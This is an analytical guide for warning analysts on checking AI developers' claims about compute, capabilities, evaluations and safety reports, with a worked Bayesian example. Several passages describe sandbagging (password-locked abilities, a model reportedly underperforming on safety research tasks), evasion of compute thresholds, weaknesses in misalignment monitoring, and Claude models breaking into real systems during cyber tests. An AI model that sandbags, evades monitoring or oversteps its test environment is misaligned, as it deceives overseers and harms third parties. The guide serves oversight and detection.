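The two laws describe what to count differently. The preamble to the EU Act includes pre-training, synthetic data generation (using AI to write training text) and fine-tuning. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data. If every amount in the table were ten times as large, the pre-training figure would be just below California's threshold and the next total would be above it.

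If a developer published only the pre-training figure in a launch post but gave the Commission the full amount, the low public figure would mislead readers without breaking the Act's threshold rule. An outsider's estimate also can't prove a violation when it is this close to the threshold. If an analyst knows the number of active parameters but can only narrow the training data to 15–25 trillion tokens, her estimate runs from 0.9 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

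### Small models with expensive teachers

The compute figure for a small model distilled from a stronger one can leave out far more. Suppose a developer trains a "teacher" with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then trains a "student" with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the teacher generated. Training the student takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the teacher's text takes another 10²⁴. The student's total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the EU threshold, but it excludes the teacher's training, which took six times the threshold.

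DeepSeek's figures for V3 work out at about $1.7 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, the student cost about $6 million and the teacher about $100 million. The $6 million figure shows what a company that already has a strong model would spend to make another. A newcomer would have to spend more, unless it could use another company's open-weight model as its teacher.

DeepSeek's figure for V3 left out research costs, which widen the gap further. If a developer doesn't say what its cost figure covers, an analyst should assume it covers only the final training run.

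### Ways around the EU Act

Yew and colleagues studied conduct they call "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". They included only behaviour that follows the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose and makes economic sense, and they sorted it into three tiers.

| What the company tries to do | How an AI developer might do it | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside the law's scope | Run the model abroad and have a person there make the final decision, so that the output arguably isn't used in the EU | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
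| Claim an exemption | Present commercial work as scientific research, or release an "open-source" model with key parts missing | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| Get into a less regulated category | Present an education product as a general-purpose model, or keep training compute below the threshold | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules |

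Many of these methods change a product's legal status without hiding what it can do. Anyone can test an education product, for instance, whatever its maker calls it. Warning analysts should worry more about three methods in the last tier that distort the evidence.

Yew and colleagues call one of these "benchmark shopping", which means choosing tests that make a model look less capable. Launch posts do the opposite and select results that flatter the model. Benchmark shopping conflicts with marketing, since a company can hardly advertise the world's best programming model while telling regulators that it is mediocre at programming. Low scores are therefore most suspicious on tests that few customers care about, such as those for biological weapons capabilities.

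Sandbagging means making a model do worse on a test than it could. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They compare this with Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced cars' emissions during official tests. Volkswagen's deception is proven, but the experiment shows only that sandbagging is possible, not that any company has done it.

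The third method, "FLOP-gaming", includes distillation, small and efficient models, and decentralised training, which spreads the work across many devices and makes the total FLOP hard to measure. A developer could then plausibly say it did not know it had crossed the threshold. Yew and colleagues want technical standards to specify how to count FLOP in such cases, and suggest that independent assessors carry out risk assessments.

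Developers can also avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, among the five main obstacles to a licensing system. Another is that a compute threshold might not correctly separate safe models from dangerous ones.

Finally, a model may deliberately underperform on a test, even if its developer wants an accurate score. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks.

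### Two statements from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains partly to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

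Second-hand reports word Kavukcuoglu's claim about recursive self-improvement differently. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) calls it "a major factor", while *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability* (Faridi, 2026) calls it "a significant factor". Both paraphrase the same interview, so they count as one source, and an analyst should find the original words before relying on either adjective.

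The two statements can both be true if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it three times as fast. The whole project then takes 80% as long, so it moves 1.25 times as fast. A company that can measure its pace only to within 30% would find no significant acceleration, yet its chief might reasonably call AI a major factor. The News International's figures are consistent with this explanation. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

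Both can also be true if research is getting harder. Suppose a laboratory's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index, but would now improve by only 8 without AI's help. If AI adds the missing 2 points, the pace stays the same even though AI accounts for a fifth of the gains. A steady trend therefore does not show that AI is contributing little.

Timing explains less. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, so Kavukcuoglu had more to talk about than the report could cover. But those models were probably well into development when Google wrote the report.

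The statements about why the models improved are harder to reconcile. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, Kavukcuoglu emphasised AI's help. An improvement can have several causes, but if AI's help was important enough to emphasise in November, Google should probably have mentioned it in October too.

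The audiences also differed. Regulators and safety researchers read safety reports, while investors read the Financial Times. Google's own safety rules call for stronger precautions if AI greatly accelerates research, which gave it a motive to understate the acceleration in October. In November it had a motive to overstate the acceleration to investors, because its parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. These motives don't show that Google did either.

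Kavukcuoglu was more specific on the company's own podcast on November 19. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports him saying that AI agents already controlled some of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments, but that the laboratory was still far from a complete cycle without human intervention. Google did not disclose how much computing power the agents controlled or how much of the recent improvement came from automated research.

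Part of the apparent conflict comes from the term "recursive self-improvement", which can cover anything from help with debugging to a system that designs its successor alone. Toner, Beers and colleagues describe the same divide among observers in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop. Some see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing tools.

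AI is probably speeding up Google's research somewhat, but Google has published no evidence of a speed-up as large as the twofold one METR estimated at Anthropic. The interview justifies reading this part of Google's next safety report closely, but it is weak evidence that October's finding was false. A figure for the share of computing power under the agents' control would be more useful than another qualitative description, especially if Google reported it regularly.

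### Checks that reveal understatement

Each of the checks below can produce a suspicious result for an innocent reason, so an analyst should look for at least two that agree.

| Check | Suspicious result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate compute from parameters and tokens | The total is well above the published figure | The figure covers one stage, and the developer says so |
| Compare the model with others trained on similar compute | It is much better than all of them | The developer found a more efficient method |
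| Compare its scores on related tests | It is excellent at programming but poor at hacking | Its training covered little hacking |
| Train an open-weight model briefly on a few correct answers | Its score on new questions jumps | It had misunderstood the format of the test |
| Compare what the developer told regulators, customers and investors | The accounts differ | They use different dates or definitions |

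The second check would have flagged DeepSeek's V3, but the model's published design explained why it performed so well for its compute. If a developer offers no such explanation, the most likely omissions are distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A score well below chance is a particularly useful sign of sandbagging. A model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tests. A model that scores ten has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them, unless the tester marked the test incorrectly. A model that sandbags carefully would score 25 or slightly more, so an ordinary low score does not rule out sandbagging.

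An analyst can also check whether the compute figures for many models cluster just below a threshold. Suppose that 20 models have published figures between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the figures were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 8% of them, or one or two models, would fall in the last tenth below the EU threshold (between 9 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵). Six or more would fall there by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Such a cluster would suggest that developers were trying to stay below the threshold, but some might have done so honestly by stopping training early. To find out which had only changed what they counted, the analyst would need to ask each developer whether its figure included later training stages, reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

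## Using evidence the developer does not control

An analyst who asks a developer which training stages its compute figure covers still relies on the developer for the answer. Other evidence reaches outsiders because a law requires its disclosure, an independent tester found it, or an employee decided to talk. Developers usually have some control over this evidence, but less than they have over their own statements.

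| Source | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm | How a developer can still shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reports on internal models | How the developer describes its risks to a regulator | Whether the description is accurate | It decides which uses and changes are large enough to report |
| Securities filings | Revenue, losses and large contracts | What an unreleased model can do | It decides which facts matter to investors |
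| Outside evaluators | Some abilities of one version of a model | The upper limit of those abilities | It chooses the evaluator, the version, the time allowed and the redactions |
| Insiders | That a practice or a disagreement exists | How common or serious it is | It limits who knows what, and writes the employment contracts |

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, set nearly the same rules for internal models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. They must report a serious safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people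 are in imminent danger.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. An analyst outside government won't see them, but the official she is advising may be able to ask for them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives regulators less detail about internal models than about those on the market. Developers that sign it must provide a "high-level description" of their safety processes. They must give regulators a detailed report on a particular model, with test results, only when they place it on the market. But they must report serious incidents even if they never release the model involved.

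Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identify three gaps in these rules as they stood in January 2026. One concerns scope, because both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A developer could move gradually from experimenting with a model to depending on it without deciding that extensive use had begun.

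Another gap is timing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company does not have to report the changes early if it judged each one too small to matter.

The last gap is that the states have no independent way to check the summaries they receive, which come without the underlying test data. New York, unlike California, makes large developers register, but its register does not list their internal models. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors at the plants.

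Developers also write the frameworks themselves. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Calvin is right, Anthropic could comply with that document while giving outsiders little assurance about its internal models.

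The frameworks are still useful to outsiders because they are public. Developers must publish any material change within 30 days, so an analyst can save each version and compare them. If a company raises the threshold for a dangerous capability shortly before reporting that its models are below it, the finding is less reassuring.

### Statements to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a fact whose absence makes it misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and deliberate lies can lead to prison. Directors can escape liability for mistakes by showing that they investigated properly, so they have a reason to ask questions before they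 sign.

Anthropic filed its registration statement in late October 2026, with the share price and many other numbers still blank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, noted that its message to investors differed from what it told other audiences. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports what a filing of November 2 added:

- Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.
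- Revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing by about 144% the quarter before.
- The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.
- It had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

The commitments equal about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's annualized rate of $68 billion. A company would be unlikely to sign such contracts unless it expected to grow enormously. As with any costly signal, the terms matter more than the total, especially how much Anthropic could cancel and whether its suppliers are also its investors.

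The filing also gave outsiders better information than they had before. In October, Calvin had put Anthropic's computing deals at $500 billion. The two totals may not cover the same contracts, but the filing's total carries legal liability and includes deals that the company may never have announced.

Slower revenue growth is poor evidence that Anthropic's models were improving more slowly. A chip shortage would also limit sales, as would withholding a strong model, which Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Financial figures are a much better guide to how many customers a company can serve than to what its best internal model can do.

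A developer can still shape a filing. It need not disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider unimportant, and it can ask to keep some contract terms confidential. Lawyers also fill the risk section with every danger that might later lead to a lawsuit, so a warning there that AI could cause catastrophic harm is weak evidence that the company has seen such a danger. A new and specific risk that was absent from the previous filing is more informative.

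Some of the best checks on a developer's claims come from other companies. If a developer says it has a huge computing contract, the supplier may have to report it too, and the supplier's lawyers have no reason to protect the developer's image.

### How long evaluators get

Companies often let outside evaluators test a model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research, with some human checks, so an analyst should check any figure she relies on against the original system card.

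| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Every period in the table is shorter, and AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of that time. Many companies disclose no period, so those in the table may not be typical.

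A short test is more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it, because evaluators need time to find the tools and instructions that bring out its best work. A model that fails to build a working cyberattack in three days might have succeeded in the third week, whereas a success on the second day is enough to show that it can. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

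Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, to find a level of difficulty the model could not reach. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests alone. METR still thought, based partly on its trend data and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

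Evaluators may test a different version of a model from the one the company releases. For example, METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5. The phrase "independently evaluated before release" is therefore of little use to readers unless they know which version the evaluator tested, for how long, and what the evaluator was free to publish.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. The part on misalignment argued, among other things, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if it occurred. The public version had redactions, but METR read the internal one.

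In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

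Someone who read only the public version would thus have reached about the right conclusion but been too confident in one of the reasons for it. A simplified calculation shows when that overconfidence matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic if it could. The risk then depends on how likely the model is to be capable enough and how often monitoring would miss the attempt.

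| Chance that the model is capable enough | Risk if monitoring misses 20% of attempts | Risk if it misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 1% | 3% |

A mistake about the quality of the monitoring hardly changes the risk of a catastrophe when the model is weak, but adds two percentage points when it is strong. An argument that relies on limited capabilities also goes out of date. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grew by a factor of about 2.5 between mid-July and early December. An official who reads in December that METR agreed the risk was low should remember that this judgment dates from July.

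Nobody has shown that Anthropic withheld the examples to make its monitoring look better, and detailed accounts of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the missing examples all made the monitoring look worse, so readers should not assume that redacted material would not have changed their assessment.

Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's review as relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR says it did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

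METR (2026) had come to a similar verdict in May on Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, which included a small staff survey that counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a field of research since its release. Neither kind of evidence came from Anthropic, and the second could not exist for a model that the company used only internally.

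### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Another part of the August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version described the effect as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

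METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the published phrase. That phrase was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far too small to measure. METR's own estimate of the pace of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

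In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This disagreement matters to warning analysts despite the agreement that immediate risk was low, because an early warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk is high.

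### The terms of access

METR wrote its November assessment of Anthropic's research under better terms than its October review. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the company gave them office space and computers.

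Anthropic had no veto, but it could still redact the November assessment, and it did so heavily. But METR could tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether its own conclusions depended on the missing parts. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers should not assume that the redactions hide a single decisive document.

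| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment risks | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it, but it did neither |
| November assessment of research speed | Internal data, and interviews with about 15 staff | Redact non-public facts, which it did heavily |

Although the October review was done on worse terms, it reached readers in full, partly because METR had seen less secret material. An evaluator with deep access will usually know more than it can publish, which makes its overall judgement more valuable but harder for readers to check.

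Redactions can also vary from one project to another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR found that, apart from exceptions it named, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement is worth looking for, because if a review does not mention redactions, the reader cannot tell whether there were none or whether the evaluator was not allowed to disclose them.

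Congress could see the redacted material by subpoenaing Anthropic for the full evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this, and Mowshowitz endorses it. Until that happens, the public has to decide how far to trust METR.

### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre. It takes no money from developers for its work but accepts free use of their models. Gyges counts about 35 employees at METR and thousands at Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors answer to the government, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

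The objection about authority is the strongest, because an evaluator that depends on continued access has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer. The social ties are a reason to discount METR's reassurances, but they make its criticism more credible, since friends of the company would have preferred not to publish it. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. It also does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result in November, since its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

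Outside evaluators can also be useful before they write anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed.

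Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on how well Claude judges its own behaviour. The company had blamed the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. An analyst who had only the letter would have classified the incidents as human error, but the September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned.

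### People who leave and people who leak

Employees can reveal things that no law or contract would bring out. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Its whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while building a training system may not be covered. Kwon and Casper point out that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

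Federal securities law offers a stronger incentive to report. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Once a developer has filed with the SEC, an employee who can prove that a filing is false may therefore gain more by reporting it than one who can prove that a safety report is misleading.

Resignations are public, but one resignation is weak evidence. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving with a public warning in a given year even if the company's safety work is sound. The chance that at least one will do so that year is about 86%. If each employee's chance is five times as high at a company of the same size with poor safety work, at least one such departure is almost certain there, but still only about 1.2 times as likely as at the sound company. Five or more departures in a year would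 be about 18 times as likely. Colleagues often persuade one another to leave, however, and when they do, the figure of 18 is too high.

What departing employees say can matter more than how many leave. A resignation like Jacob Coxon's is evidence of sincerity, but an analyst learns more from a former employee who names a test the company skipped than from one who thinks the whole industry is reckless, because other people can confirm or deny the claim about the test.

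Insiders have biases for and against the company. Current employees usually own shares and want the company to do well, while former employees may be angry or may be starting an organisation that needs publicity. Insiders' views of which company is ahead deserve less weight than their accounts of their own teams. Companies can also influence what former staff say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released them from the agreements.

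Leaks are also selective, because someone chooses which document to release and when. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It would have overridden significant parts of state AI law, although Anthropic had supported SB 53. Amodei wrote a long public reply to Calvin's criticism and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The leak confirmed that the draft existed and prompted an explanation that Anthropic might not otherwise have given, but it could not show which provisions Anthropic would have insisted on.

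### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

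Outsiders can watch for the deadline, and a company that misses it will embarrass itself. But an announcement on December 31 will show only that the company has hired an auditor. The companies choose the auditors, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor that starts on time will have no agreed standard to audit against for its first month.

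An analyst can learn more from the auditor's contract, if the company publishes it. She can check whether the audit covers internal models, whether the auditor can publish its findings without the company's consent, and whether it can disclose that the company has redacted them. In November, METR had the right to disclose redactions, which is how the public knows that most of METR's best evidence is missing.

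## Combining the evidence into a warning judgement

An analyst who has read a developer's announcement, an outside test and a few news stories still has to turn them into one estimate that somebody can act on. She can do this in seven steps:

1. State the development and a date.
2. Write down the indicators, and what each would mean, before looking for them.
3. Grade each source and its content separately.
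4. Trace every report to its origin.
5. Update the starting probability.
6. Give a range.
7. Record the judgement and score it later.

This section uses an invented case set in January 2027. An analyst at a national water regulator is worried that a new model from Corvane, a fictional AI developer, may be able to break into the computers that control water pumps.

### Naming the development and its indicators

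The analyst makes her warning specific enough to turn out false, unlike "AI will soon threaten water supplies." She writes that by June 30, 2027, a publicly available model will be able to take over a mid-sized water company's pumps without expert help. The model must succeed in at least three of ten attempts on a realistic test network with people defending it. If nobody has run such a test by that date, two engineers she names in advance will judge from whatever evidence exists.

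She starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, based on the record of similar claims. She then estimates how likely each indicator would be if the development were coming and how likely it would be if not, and divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

| Indicator | Chance if the development is coming | Chance if it is not | Ratio if it appears | Ratio if it does not |
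|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane announces by January 31 that its model can break into industrial networks | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| The model breaks into an independent institute's held-out test network by February 28 | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.63 |
| A maker of pump software credits the model with finding a serious flaw by April 30 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |

Each indicator has a deadline because its absence is also evidence, though usually weaker.

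Writing the estimates down before the outcome is known makes it harder to fit them to the outcome. The Cipher Brief lists signs that might have alerted American analysts to DeepSeek in 2023, including Chinese reports of its "massive" office of 1,950 square metres. An analyst who had to give the office a ratio in 2023 would have remembered that many unsuccessful start-ups also rent large offices and chosen a number close to 1, even though the office looks significant in hindsight.

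The analyst should write down her assumptions too. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, outsiders misjudged China's progress because they assumed that better AI always required better hardware. Someone who assumed this would have watched chip shipments and missed the software that made weaker chips sufficient. The water analyst assumes that the public can get Corvane's model only if the company releases it. Once she has written that down, she can see that thieves might also publish the weights.

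### Grading the source and the content

NATO intelligence services grade reports with the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. Each grade combines a letter for the source's record with a number for how believable the individual report is.

| Letter | The source's record | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has always been dependable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
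| B | Right most of the time | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Right fairly often | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Often wrong | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Has proved untrustworthy | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No record to go by | 6 | Nothing to compare it with |

F means that the analyst can't judge the source's reliability, and 6 means that she can't judge whether the claim is true, not that the report is bad. She grades Corvane's announcement B3, because the company's published figures have usually held up but nobody has confirmed this claim. The institute's result gets A2. An anonymous post by someone who says he works at Corvane gets F3.

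Analysts are supposed to grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its report, because a reliable source can pass on bad information and an unknown one can be right. But they mostly choose matching pairs such as B2 or C3, probably because they let a source's reputation decide whether they believe what it says.

People also read the grades differently. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite a survey of 82 intelligence experts who on average took A1 to mean a 93% chance of being accurate, C3 61% and F3 53%. If an informant is right 61% of the time whichever hypothesis is true, his report has a likelihood ratio of 0.61/0.39, or about 1.6. The ratio is about 13 for A1 and 1.1 for F3. This conversion works less well for a company than for an informant who might have reported either answer, because companies seldom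 announce that a model has failed. The analyst therefore keeps the ratios from her own table and uses the grades to check them.

### Tracing reports to their origin

Intelligence officers also call Grabo's false confirmation "circular reporting". Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies repeatedly received reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Some came through a foreign intelligence service, and the Pentagon's intelligence agency added its own report. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die* concluded that these seemingly independent reports were based on forged documents that a former Italian spy had been trying to sell. One US official described "the same bad information coming in different doors". British officials, who had made a similar claim, said they had more than one source.

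French intelligence officers noticed the connection when the CIA asked about the same 500 tons of uranium that appeared in papers the Italian had offered them. Later, an inspector at the International Atomic Energy Agency searched the web and found that a letter supposedly written in 2000 cited a constitution that Niger had replaced in 1999. Checking the original letter was much more useful than counting the reports.

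The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100 chips also came to look better supported as it was repeated. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that this was his "understanding" (Fortune, 2025). Stratechery, a technology newsletter, guessed that he was thinking of a November 2024 tweet with SemiAnalysis's estimate, which covered all Hopper chips, not only H100s. The Express Tribune reported that Wang had "confirmed" the use of banned chips, and TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* attributed the claim to DeepSeek's own chief executive. Neither article added evidence, but a reader of either would have graded the claim much higher than it deserved.

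In the water case, Corvane makes its announcement and the institute's test succeeds. The analyst also finds three news stories about the model. All three quote Corvane's launch post, and none of the reporters spoke to an independent tester, so she counts the announcement once. If a reporter had interviewed an independent tester, the analyst would have given that interview its own ratio.

### Updating the probability

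To update, the analyst multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each independent piece of evidence:

1/9 × 2 × 8 = 16/9.

Odds of 16 to 9 equal a probability of 16/25, or 64%. The announcement alone would have raised the probability from 10% to only 18%.

If she had counted the three news stories as separate pieces of evidence, she would have multiplied by 2 three times:

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64/9.

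That is 88%. Counting Corvane's own post as a fourth piece of evidence would have raised it to 93%. The arithmetic is correct either way, so someone who checked only the multiplication would not find the mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the test does not share the announcement's weaknesses. If Corvane had helped design the test network, the same bias could have affected both, and the second ratio should be lower than 8.

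### Giving a range

Both ratios are guesses. The analyst thinks the ratio for the announcement could be anywhere from 1 to 3, and the ratio for the test anywhere from 4 to 12.

| Ratio for the announcement | Test ratio of 4 | Test ratio of 8 | Test ratio of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 47% | 57% |
| 2 | 47% | 64% | 73% |
| 3 | 57% | 73% | 80% |

The result reaches the extremes of 31% and 80% only if both guesses are wrong in the same direction. If only one is wrong, the result stays between 47% and 73%. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original ratios, starting at 5% gives 46% and starting at 20% gives 80%.

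The ratio for the test depends heavily on the estimated 5% chance that the model would have passed even if the development were not coming. If that chance is 10% instead, the ratio falls from 8 to 4. The analyst will therefore learn more by asking the institute how often weaker models have broken into its network than by rereading the announcement.

She must then put the result into words. Karvetski and Mandel cite research in which people took "likely" to mean 69% on average and "very likely" to mean 82%. Individual readers differ, so the analyst should give the number:

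We estimate a 64% chance (reasonable range 45–75%) that by June 30 a public AI model will be able to take over a mid-sized water company's pumps without expert help. The estimate depends mainly on one independent test; the news coverage adds nothing to the company's own claim. We will raise the estimate to about 84% if a maker of pump software has credited the model with finding a serious flaw by April 30, and lower it to about 58% if none has.

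The official can see from this what the estimate depends on and when to expect the next one.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Whether 64% justifies an alarm depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what the regulator wastes if it acts and the development does not come. Let *M* be the cost of a missed warning, meaning how much worse off the country is if the development comes and the regulator has not acted. At a probability *p*, acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

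*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

*M* is the loss that acting would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. With this definition, the formula agrees with the simpler rule of comparing a precaution's cost with the loss it prevents.

The regulator is considering two measures:

| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed warning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
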